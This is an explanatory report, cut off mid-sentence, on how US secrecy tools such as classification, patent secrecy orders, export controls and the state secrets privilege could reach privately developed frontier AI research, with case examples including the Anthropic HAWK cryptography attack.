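# Government secrecy powers over AI research in the United States

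## What is official secrecy, and who oversees secret government work?

Official secrecy is the use of government power to keep information from people who could otherwise have it. In the United States that power belongs mostly to the executive branch, meaning the president and the departments and agencies under the president, including the military and the intelligence agencies. Officials use it to protect information such as weapon designs, military plans and the names of informants. The preamble to the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the main set of rules for classified information, says that Americans need to know what their government does and that the country's progress depends on the free flow of information. But it also says that national defence has always required keeping some information confidential.

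Most of this law grew up around work that the government did itself or paid for, but frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the research behind them) comes mostly from companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies working alone made 87 of them, and universities working alone made one. The list is hand-picked and leaves out many models, but companies clearly dominate it. American institutions had a part in 50 of the models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from a left-leaning policy institute in Washington, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American developers with a clear lead.

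A government that wanted to keep frontier AI research secret would have to bind private companies and their employees to secrecy, because they produced most of the information and hold nearly all of it.

### What "secret" can mean

Outsiders lack much information about frontier AI because companies choose not to disclose it. Of the 95 models on Stanford HAI's list, developers released 80 without their training code and made the training code open source for only four. For several of their largest systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model, a rough measure of its size), the amount of training data or the length of training. These are trade secrets, which a company usually keeps to stay ahead of competitors and can ordinarily publish whenever it likes. Stanford HAI points out that withholding this information makes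 it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results, audit how a company developed a model or confirm its safety claims.

Governments also withhold their own records. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), which requires agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Companies make the models, but the test and the threshold are government information, and officials choose which developers and researchers see the assessments.

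Officials can withhold unclassified documents too. The order also called for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to covered frontier models. In August 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the framework and would not disclose its contents, although it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

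In a third situation, the government forbids a private person or company to share what they know or have made. The nearest AI example is a letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026 about its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to the models anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not shut out only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

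The letter is an imperfect example, because it restricted access to a product but left Anthropic free to talk. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published it. A patent secrecy order comes much closer to a ban on speech, because it forbids an inventor to disclose an invention at all. The Federation of American Scientists (2018), a research group that has long tracked government secrecy, calls such orders constitutionally suspect when they are imposed on private inventors. They are a form of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.

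One model can be secret in several of these ways at once. Suppose a company with an unpublished training method lets officials examine its next model. Under Executive Order 14409, that access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, so the officials must protect the company's trade secrets, while the company may receive an assessment from a classified test. Both may refuse to answer a journalist's questions about the model, for different reasons. The remedy depends on the type of secrecy. Someone who wants an agency's records can sue for them, and a company under a ban can ask a court to strike it down. Someone who wants a trade secret disclosed can usually only try to persuade the company to reveal it or Congress to require disclosure.

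### The five main legal tools

The executive branch relies on five main tools to keep information secret.

| Tool | What it does | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official formally decides that the government must withhold information because its disclosure could damage national security. | Presidential order |
| Patent secrecy order | The patent office blocks a patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. | Statute: the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 |
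| Born secret rule | Certain nuclear information ("Restricted Data") is secret from the moment anyone creates it, without any decision by an official. | Statute: the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department requires a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or releases certain technology to a foreign person. | Statute: chiefly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
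| State secrets privilege | The government withholds evidence from a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. | Court-made law: Supreme Court decisions from 1876 onwards |

The source of each power determines who can change it. A president can rewrite the classification rules alone, and presidents often have. *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), from Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, quotes a 1997 commission as saying that in the previous fifty years every administration whose party had just regained the White House, except Kennedy's, issued a new order. Presidents have since done so less often, and in May 2026 the Service still cited Obama's 2009 order as the source of the three classification levels. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether its disclosure would cause damage, serious damage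 or exceptionally grave damage to national security.

Nobody knows exactly how far Congress could limit the president's power to classify information. The Supreme Court has never directly ruled on the matter, according to the Congressional Research Service. Justices have written that the power comes primarily from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, but only in remarks that did not decide a case. They have also suggested that Congress could set its own classification procedures.

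Patent secrecy orders, the born secret rule and export controls have a firmer but narrower legal basis. Congress wrote the limits into the statutes, and people affected by an order can argue in court that officials exceeded those limits. Soon after the June letter, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to throw out the directive, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory authority.

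These three statutory powers are also the ones that most plainly reach private work. Patent secrecy orders can cover inventions the government neither owns nor controls, which the Federation of American Scientists calls remarkable. The born secret rule goes further in one respect, since it needs no order. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that most classified information is "born in the open" and becomes secret only when an official acts. A student who worked out a nuclear weapon design alone, however, would already be holding Restricted Data. Classification and the state secrets privilege, by contrast, mainly protect information that the government already has. Whether a president could stretch classification to cover a private laboratory's research is a harder legal question.

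Judges created the state secrets privilege and decide whether a particular claim of it is valid, sometimes without first looking at the evidence. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) describes a compromise in which a judge examines the government's claim more closely when the other party badly needs the information, and may otherwise accept the claim based on the government's own account.

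### Who oversees secret work

Secret government work still has people whose job, or whose right, is to check it:

- Congressional committees question officials, control budgets and write the laws that agencies must follow.
- Courts rule on whether the executive branch has broken the law, when someone with the standing to sue brings a case.
- Inspectors general are watchdogs inside the agencies, who audit programmes and investigate misconduct.
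- The press and the public can request federal agency records under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), subject to exemptions, one of which covers properly classified information.
- Outside evaluators are technical experts, independent of the organisation that built or uses an AI system, who test what it can do and how it fails.

All of these overseers depend to some degree on the executive branch for information. Congress needs classified material to do its work but can find it hard to obtain, and most of what it receives comes from the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). A member of the House may also have at most two personal aides with a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information after a background check.

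The public has some ways to challenge secrecy despite the FOIA exemption. Congress amended FOIA so that a judge can consider afresh whether an agency properly withheld a record, instead of taking the agency's word for it. Under certain procedures, anyone in the United States can also ask an agency to declassify intelligence, though the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the agency that produced the information makes the final decision.

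Several of these checks cover government agencies, but most frontier AI research happens at private companies. People can use FOIA to request agency records, but not the files of OpenAI or Anthropic. An inspector general investigates an agency and its programmes, and has no general authority to inspect AI companies. Congress can call company executives to testify, and courts can hear suits against companies, but the people best placed to notice a problem in a private model day to day are its developers, its users and the outside researchers who test it. If the government made the research secret, most of the users and outside researchers would lose access, and official overseers would have to look for these problems themselves, which they have not done before.

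Outside evaluators have the weakest legal position on the list, because their access generally depends on someone's consent. The closest official counterpart is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department, which made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the testing. NIST is independent of the companies and can be a useful check on them, but it is a poor check on the president because it is part of the executive branch.

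### Secret research and secret use

Secrecy can cover how an AI system is built or what the government does with it. When the research is secret, outsiders cannot obtain the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with enough computing power run it) or the algorithmic insights (the methods and design knowledge that make systems better or cheaper to train). When the use is secret, outsiders cannot find out which agency runs a system, what decisions it informs, whom those decisions affect or how often it gets things wrong.

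Official secrecy and trade secrecy can each exist without the other. OpenAI sells access to its models to the public, and according to the Center for American Progress, it has signed a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems. Much about the company and its products is therefore public, but what officials do with its models on those systems is not. Such use will probably grow. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. Conversely, a benefits office could publish every decision it makes with the help of a model whose training method remains a trade secret.

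The distinction matters because the main arguments for secrecy are about protecting the research, not concealing how the government uses it. A rival state that steals model weights can run the model itself, and one that learns a valuable algorithmic insight can train a better model of its own. Criminals could misuse a stolen model with its safeguards removed. Executive Order 14409 commits the government to guarding American intellectual property against theft by adversaries. The main argument for oversight is the fear of unchecked executive power, which is mostly about how the government uses AI. Someone whom an agency has wrongly flagged as a threat needs to know that a model played a part and how reliable it was, but usually doesn't need the weights. In principle, a government could guard the weights closely and still account fully for what it does with them.

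In practice, it is hard to separate the uses of AI from the capabilities and research behind them. Revealing a use can reveal a capability. If a foreign army learned that American analysts were using a model to find its hidden launchers, it would hide them differently. Some judges accept a broader version of this argument, which Elsea and Liu describe as the "mosaic theory": an adversary can piece together a secret from fragments that look harmless individually. Overseeing a use can also require knowledge of the research. An inspector checking whether a targeting system is fit for its job will need its test results, and may need to know what data its developers trained it on.

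Secrecy about equipment can also hide evidence about conduct. In *United States v. Reynolds*, the 1953 case behind the modern state secrets privilege, the widows of three civilians sued the government after a military aircraft crashed while testing secret electronics. They asked for the Air Force's accident report to try to prove negligence. The Air Force refused to hand it over, citing the secrecy of the mission, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

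## Can the president classify AI research done by private companies?

Under the current rules, officials cannot classify research that a company does on its own, with its own money and without any classified information, but they can classify much of what the same company does for the government. That limit comes from one phrase in President Obama's Executive Order 13526. A president could rewrite the phrase, but courts probably would not enforce the new version against a company that had never agreed to keep the government's secrets.

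The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees classification, cited it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules. According to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*, President Trump gave agencies 45 days to report which of their policies lead them to classify more material than national security requires.

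### The four conditions

Under the Obama administration's order, an official may classify information only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has "original classification authority", which is permission to decide that something is secret in the first place.
2. The United States government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into at least one of eight categories.
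4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The president and vice president can classify information, as can agency heads and other officials whom the president designates. They can delegate this authority in writing to other government officials, but not to anyone at a company.

The third condition would exclude very little frontier AI research. One of its categories is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Others include cryptology, the development of weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security. A model's ability to break into computer networks would fit at least one of these categories.

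The fourth condition is harder for an official to meet, though probably not much harder in the case of frontier AI. The order defines damage as harm to the national defence or foreign relations. If a laboratory found a way to train models at a tenth of the usual cost, an official could plausibly argue that publishing it would help a rival military catch up. The severity of the expected damage determines whether the information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. If officials have significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one, and if they have significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, they must leave it unclassified. But nobody can sue to enforce that last rule, because the order provides that it creates no right to judicial review.

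Classification is also supposed to end. An official who cannot name an earlier declassification date must normally set one ten years away, or up to 25 years away if the information is sensitive enough. A training method from 2016 would have little military value today, so even ten years could keep most AI secrets hidden until they no longer mattered.

### When private work becomes the government's information

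The second condition decides most cases involving AI companies. The order even defines "information" as knowledge that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so any other knowledge falls outside it. A training method that a company developed for its own products belongs to the company, however dangerous it might be in the wrong hands.

The government usually gains the power to classify a private company's research through a contract. The company first needs a facility clearance, the corporate equivalent of an employee's security clearance. The agency then writes security requirements into the contract and attaches a specification of which elements are classified. The federal rules for contractors cover secrets "disclosed to, or developed by" them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), so a company can be required to keep secret something its own engineers invented.

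The company then does most of the daily work of classification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification*, contractor employees must apply the right markings whenever they summarise, restate or build on classified information. This derivative classification needs no new decision by a government official, because the employees are applying one that an official has already made.

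Under the same regulation, information that a contractor produces outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified material to which the company already had access. The government must also at least partly own the information, have produced or commissioned it, or control it. A defence contract therefore doesn't make all of a company's information classifiable. But a contractor that believes its own discovery should be classified must protect it as if it were, and send it to an interested agency. The executive order gives the agency 30 days to decide. A cautious company could thus delay its own publication without any official having asked it to.

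NASA has followed much the same principle. Under *§ 1203.410 Limitations*, in a 2008 edition of its rules, the agency could not classify the product of non-government research unless the product drew on classified information or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. *§ 1203.405 Proprietary information* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, covered private proposals that NASA declined to fund but would have wanted to classify if they were "under Government jurisdiction". NASA was to explain its concerns to the contractor where it could, and tell the contractor to guard the proposal while another agency gave an advisory opinion. Officials evidently thought that they could not classify a private document merely because they had received it, but they could still press the contractor to keep it secret.

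Commercial models can also run on classified networks. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. It transferred the model weights that year. The laboratory's prompts and results can be classified because government scientists and contractors produce them for the government. But OpenAI made the original weights for general commercial use, and giving the laboratory a copy did not turn the company's own copy into government information.

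If a laboratory trained its copy of an OpenAI model on classified weapons data, the new weights might store some of that data, and a user might be able to extract it with the right questions. Officials could therefore reasonably treat the new weights as classified. OpenAI would still own the original model but could not simply take the retrained version for its own use. It would be harder to decide whether any general lessons its engineers learned from the work, such as a better way to train on scarce data, were secret. The classification specification might not make this clear, and the engineers would still know those lessons when they returned to commercial projects.

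More companies are likely to face these questions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that the president's June 2026 memorandum called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries. Guarding a model does not classify it, since a company can keep the weights secure and still publish whatever it likes about them. But each new partnership gives officials more information that they helped to produce.

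The most uncertain word in the second condition is "control", which the order does not define. The power to decide who may use a model, which the government exercised for three weeks over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, does not seem to amount to control. If regulating a product were enough, the government would "control" the designs of every drug and aircraft, and the contractor rules would not need a test for whether a company had used classified material. However, an official might argue otherwise, and the attorney general interprets the order when an agency head asks. The order gives outsiders no right to challenge that interpretation.

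### Could a president rewrite the order?

A president could delete the second condition by issuing a new order. That order would bind every federal agency, but it might not bind a private company.

The best precedent for the president is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a Supreme Court decision from 1988. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. He appealed to the board that hears civil service disputes, but the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the substance of the Navy's decision. The majority reasoned that predicting who might leak a secret is a matter of judgement, which outsiders without the relevant expertise should not second-guess. It also wrote that the commander in chief's power over "information bearing on national security" did not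 depend on Congress.

Courts have since relied on *Egan* when deferring to the executive on secrecy. The president's lawyers could point out that the opinion's phrase "information bearing on national security" is not limited to the government's own information. They could add that a commander in chief who may keep a government weapon design secret should also be able to stop a company from publishing something just as dangerous.

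But *Egan* concerned a government job at a government base, and the Court left room for Congress to set different rules. A better precedent for private property is the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. *Security Classification of Information*, a history by Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explains that executive orders generally govern how agencies manage their own work. Congress has approved the classification orders only implicitly, for instance by exempting properly classified documents from FOIA. It has also passed separate statutes to impose secrecy on private inventors and private nuclear research. Congress would have had little need for those statutes if presidents could already classify private information.

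The First Amendment is a further obstacle. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think a scheme for classifying AI research would be sound policy, but expect courts to treat it as a "classic prior restraint". The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think the Constitution protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. A court might accept such a restraint on instructions for a weapon that anyone could build next week, but would be much harder to persuade that a more efficient training method was an immediate threat, because the harm would depend on what a rival did with it over several years.

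### The limits, and who enforces them

Even when information meets all four conditions, officials may not classify it to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. If an agency's model had wrongly flagged thousands of travellers, the agency could not lawfully classify the error rate to avoid a scandal, but it could do so if it honestly believed that an adversary would exploit the figure. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell which motive the agency had.

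The order also forbids officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". Much of the work behind frontier models is applied engineering, which this rule doesn't cover, and an administration that treats AI as central to military power will easily find that basic AI research is clearly related to national security.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), gives university researchers more protection. It followed a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, which found that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss. The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and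 applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and says it should stay unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. An agency that wants to control such research for national security reasons must classify it. Before awarding the money, the agency must consider whether classification is needed. It may not restrict unclassified fundamental research in other ways unless a statute allows it.

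A university group with a federal grant to study how neural networks learn could invoke this policy, but OpenAI generally could not, because the definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The directive does not guarantee that funded work will stay open, since agencies must periodically review existing grants for possible classification.

Almost everyone who enforces these limits works for the executive branch. People with authorised access to a secret can challenge its classification within their agency. Contractors can do the same, and can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel if they have no answer after 120 days. They must keep the information secret in the meantime. The director of the oversight office can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order. The agency can appeal to the president,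 and the information stays secret until the president decides.

The appeals panel consists of senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the president's national security staff. It also hears appeals from members of the public who have asked an agency to declassify a particular document. In its first two decades, the panel released at least part of most documents it ruled on, according to the oversight office's annual reports. But these were mostly old records, and someone had to know enough about each one to ask for it.

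The panel also has a large backlog. ISOO counted more than 1,200 pending appeals in August 2026, over half of which reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline. The office announced reforms that month, including sending neglected cases back to the agencies and resolving similar appeals together. A company that waited several years for a ruling on an AI method would gain little from winning. Going to court is no easier for the public, because judges in FOIA cases rarely order an agency to release information it insists is properly classified.

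### Penalties for disclosure

Breaking the executive order is not in itself a crime. The order provides for administrative punishments such as a reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal or loss of access to classified information. On paper, these apply equally to officials who classify too much. An engineer who works on classified projects can lose their job if they lose their clearance, and after *Egan*, anyone outside the agency is unlikely to reconsider the reasons.

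Criminal penalties come from statutes:

- The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes unauthorised disclosure of national defence information with up to ten years in prison for each offence. Someone who passes it to a foreign government, intending to harm the United States or help the foreign country, can get a life sentence or, in some cases, death.
- A separate section carries up to ten years for disclosing classified information about codes and ciphers, including the cryptographic systems of the United States or any foreign government.
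- An official or contractor who knowingly takes classified documents to an unauthorised place can get up to five years.

The main provisions of the Espionage Act protect information "relating to the national defense" and do not use the word "classified", so in theory they could cover a private discovery. But courts have generally read them to cover only information that the government itself holds closely, which makes them hard to apply to a researcher who made a discovery independently.

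Prosecutors have also been reluctant to bring leak cases, because a public trial can reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher cite only a few such cases in the decades before 2009 and at least a dozen under President Obama. Agencies often prefer to punish leakers administratively. But even without a trial, a company with large defence contracts could lose its facility clearance and future business, which depend on the same agencies.

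### A worked example: the attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that officials might well have wanted to see first. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had reached the third round of a competition run by the standards agency NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

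Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, and the larger keys remained impractical to break. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), added that the attack did not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme on its way to becoming a standard. He also pointed out that the model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, but had used no fundamentally new mathematics.

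**If a company with no government contract found the attack**, officials could not have classified it under the current order. The attack would meet the third condition, because cryptology is one of the eight categories, but the government would not have owned, commissioned or controlled the result. NIST, a federal agency, ran the competition, but that makes no difference because it had invited the public to look for flaws. Of the three cases, this is the closest to what happened. Anthropic has done other work for the government, but it presents the attack as its own research and mentions no contract for it.

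If the same company had found the attack under a defence contract, the answer would depend on what the contract covered. If the Pentagon had hired the company to look for weaknesses in signature schemes, the attack would be information produced for the government, and an official could classify it after identifying some damage from disclosure. If the contract specification already listed such attacks as classified, the company's staff would have to mark the result themselves. Under a contract for something unrelated, such as logistics software, the government could classify the attack only if the company had drawn on classified material and the government had some ownership or control of the result.

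If scientists at a national laboratory had found the attack, the government would clearly meet the second condition, even if they had used a commercial model. The argument would be about damage. An official could say that American codebreakers might one day have exploited the flaw if foreign governments had adopted HAWK, or that publication would show rivals how good AI had become at this kind of work. But secrecy would have risked letting a weak scheme become an American standard, and rivals could have found the flaw themselves with the same familiar tools. An official could probably have classified the attack lawfully, but it would have been a poor decision.

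Before publishing the attack, Anthropic gave advance copies to government and industry partners and discussed the implications with them. In June it had told HAWK's designers, an international team that included researchers at Leiden University (*AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), so people outside the United States knew of the attack weeks before publication. Anthropic does not report that any official asked it to delay or remove anything.

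Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model breaks a cryptographic system that people already rely on. The case for secrecy would then be much stronger, at least until engineers could replace the system, because criminals and foreign spies could use the attack immediately. But as with HAWK, the second condition would prevent officials from classifying the attack if an independent company found it, however much damage they expected. They could still ask the company to wait.

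## What does a patent secrecy order do, and could it reach AI inventions?

A patent secrecy order stops a patent from being granted and bars the inventor from disclosing the invention. Unlike classification under the current executive order, it can bind someone who has never worked for the government. A secrecy order could cover an AI invention, but only after someone applied for a patent on it, and AI companies can keep their most valuable methods out of patent applications.

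The power exists because patents require publication. In return for a temporary monopoly, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. That description can help a foreign army more than the product would. In 1950, a Navy patent lawyer testified about a paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months without slowing down. He said he could give anyone a barrel of it and they would be unable to copy it in any reasonable time, but a patent application would disclose everything. His testimony appears in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a study of secrecy orders by the House Committee on Government Operations. A commercial AI model is a little like the paint, because users see its answers but cannot easily work out how the developer trained it.

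Congress first allowed secrecy orders in 1917, but only in wartime. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended them to peacetime. The committee complained that Congress had never explained why.

### How the government imposes an order

Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen applications for national security risks. In a 2025 court filing, the patent examiners' union said that 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners did this screening and that they spent little more than two minutes on each application. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* explains that the union was trying to show that security was a minor part of the office's work.

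The screeners work from a classified list of sensitive technologies. The latest version that outsiders can read dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats, solar generators and noise devices for psychological warfare, according to the law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026). The government released a 2009 version but blacked out almost everything except the broad headings.

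The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* lets the interested agency require a secrecy order when its head thinks that publication *might* be "detrimental to the national security". This standard applies when the government has a property interest in the invention, usually because it owns the invention or paid for its development.

For a purely private invention, the Commissioner for Patents first decides whether publication might harm national security. If so, the commissioner lets the defence agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security, inspect the application. A secrecy order then requires one of them to conclude that publication *would* harm national security. Officials call these "John Doe" orders.

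"Would" is a stricter test than "might", but the Act does not define "detrimental". The Federation of American Scientists considers "detrimental" a lower standard than the "damage" that officials must expect before they classify something. The agency does not have to convince anyone else, because the commissioner must issue an order once the agency asks for one. The House committee wrote that the patent office "waits table for invention secrecy", and found that agency heads had delegated the decision to officials far below them.

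An order lasts for one year, but the agency can renew it every year for as long as it decides that the national interest requires it. An order in force during a war continues until a year after the fighting ends, and one in force during a national emergency declared by the president continues until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950, during the Korean War, kept secrecy orders in force without yearly review until March 1979. The emergency rule is still in the Act, and presidents have declared many emergencies since then, but the patent office's *Secrecy and License to Export* (USPTO, 2026) still describes agencies renewing orders one year at a time.

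### What an order forbids

Anyone who knows about a secrecy order and deliberately discloses the invention, or material information about it, can get up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The USPTO can also treat the application as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses any claim to compensation.

Withdrawing a patent application may not free the inventor from a secrecy order. The House committee found that the patent office applied an order to the subject matter of the application, so it still bound inventors who had given up on the patent. The committee thought this raised serious due process questions.

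Some orders are looser than others. The USPTO issues three types:

- The first type lets people use the technical information fairly widely, but prevents any publication or disclosure that would amount to an unlawful export.
- The second covers applications that contain classified information, which the inventor must handle like any other classified material.
- The third is a general order for cases that the other two do not fit, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department.

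An inventor cannot avoid the screening by filing abroad first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to apply for a foreign patent before filing at home or within six months afterward. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who deliberately files abroad without the licence faces the same criminal penalties as for breaking a secrecy order, and normally loses the right to an American patent. This rule would cover a method that Anthropic developed in San Francisco but not one that Google DeepMind developed entirely in London.

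Inventors can petition the USPTO to lift an order, or to let them disclose the invention to particular people. But the USPTO forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. If the agency refuses, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, usually without knowing exactly why the agency objected to the invention.

### How many orders there are

The number of orders in force has grown fairly steadily, from 5,241 in fiscal 2011 to 6,471 in fiscal 2024. The 2024 figure is higher than the 6,149 that the House committee reported for the end of 1958, in the middle of the cold war. The figures up to 2024 come from the USPTO, and the most recent of them are collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures come from a patent attorney's talk, *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), which gave no source.

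| Fiscal year | Orders in force | New orders | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,445 | 139 | 21 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 39 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 (Hansen) | 6,543 | not given | 18 |

Hansen's total is plausible because it implies a net increase of 72, close to the yearly increases from 2021 to 2023. But USPTO figures would be better evidence, particularly for the count of 18 John Doe orders, which varies a lot from year to year.

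New orders nearly tripled in 2024, and the published figures don't explain why. The Navy and the Air Force requested almost four-fifths of that year's new orders, and none covered a purely private invention. From 2020 to 2024, John Doe orders, which cover private inventions, made up about 11% of all new orders, so most new orders covered work that the government owned or supported.

Both kinds of order are rare. The USPTO's director, Squires (2026), testified that the agency received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before. On those figures, about one application in 1,300 led to a secrecy order in 2024, and about one in 26,000 led to a John Doe order in 2025.

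### The encryption cases of 1978

The most relevant precedents for AI involve encryption, another field where academics and small companies had begun to compete with the government. In 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order after he applied to patent an encryption device. The order threatened him with a fine and prison. It gave no reason for the secrecy, no duration and no information about whether he could appeal, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) later confirmed that the NSA was behind the order.

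Carl Nicolai and his colleagues in Seattle received an order the same year for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. A declassified NSA history, quoted on Schneier's (2021) page *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, shows that the agency was divided. Its research and communications security directorates thought the invention should not be secret. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that Nicolai was using well-known techniques and that it was too late to hide them. But the operations directorate argued for secrecy and prevailed.

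Both cases caused a public outcry. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. Public pressure and private lobbying seem to have mattered more than the formal procedure, at least for Davida. Howard Bremer, who handled the patent application, wrote in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (July 1978) that his side had not used the official remedies, and he credited the university administration's approaches to the government. A company like OpenAI could presumably attract at least as much attention and lobby much harder, but an unknown inventor could not count on either.

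Davida's case also raised the question of who can seek a secrecy order for a federally funded university invention, including an AI method. According to a comment on Schneier's page, his patent acknowledged grants from the National Science Foundation. The House committee argued that when an agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may request an order, so the patent office should not show the application to the NSA or the Pentagon. But the committee also found it unsettled whether a nonexclusive licence, which the government normally gets to university inventions it funds, counts as a property interest. If it does, the Foundation would decide whether to seek secrecy for an AI method developed with its money, and would only have to believe that publication might be harmful. If it does not, the defence agencies could review the application but would have to meet the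 stricter test.

### Compensation and free speech in court

An inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. This right begins when the USPTO decides that it would grant the patent if not for the order. If the agency that requested the order thinks $1 million is fair, but the inventor wants more and they fail to settle, the agency can pay at most 75% of its estimate, or $750,000, and the inventor can sue for the rest. An inventor who has not made such a claim can instead sue in the Court of Federal Claims after the government lifts the order and the patent issues.

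Courts have allowed such suits in principle, even while an order is in force. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court accepted that a judge could hear a claim in private if there was no serious risk of revealing military secrets. But as Nestor explains, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, and would probably succeed if the inventor's case depended on new classified information.

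Inventors also find it very hard to prove damage. Hansen notes that compensation cannot be speculative, and an inventor who was never allowed to sell a product has no sales figures to show a judge. The House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". It heard that inventors had filed only 29 administrative claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the armed services' patent board had requested. The department denied ten of the claims. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961, plus yearly licence payments, for a radar invention, but the government had used the invention, and the settlement also covered infringement of the later patent.

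No court is known to have decided whether a secrecy order violates the First Amendment. The House committee found no such ruling in 1980, and Nestor's search of the case law found only two relevant suits that even raised the issue:

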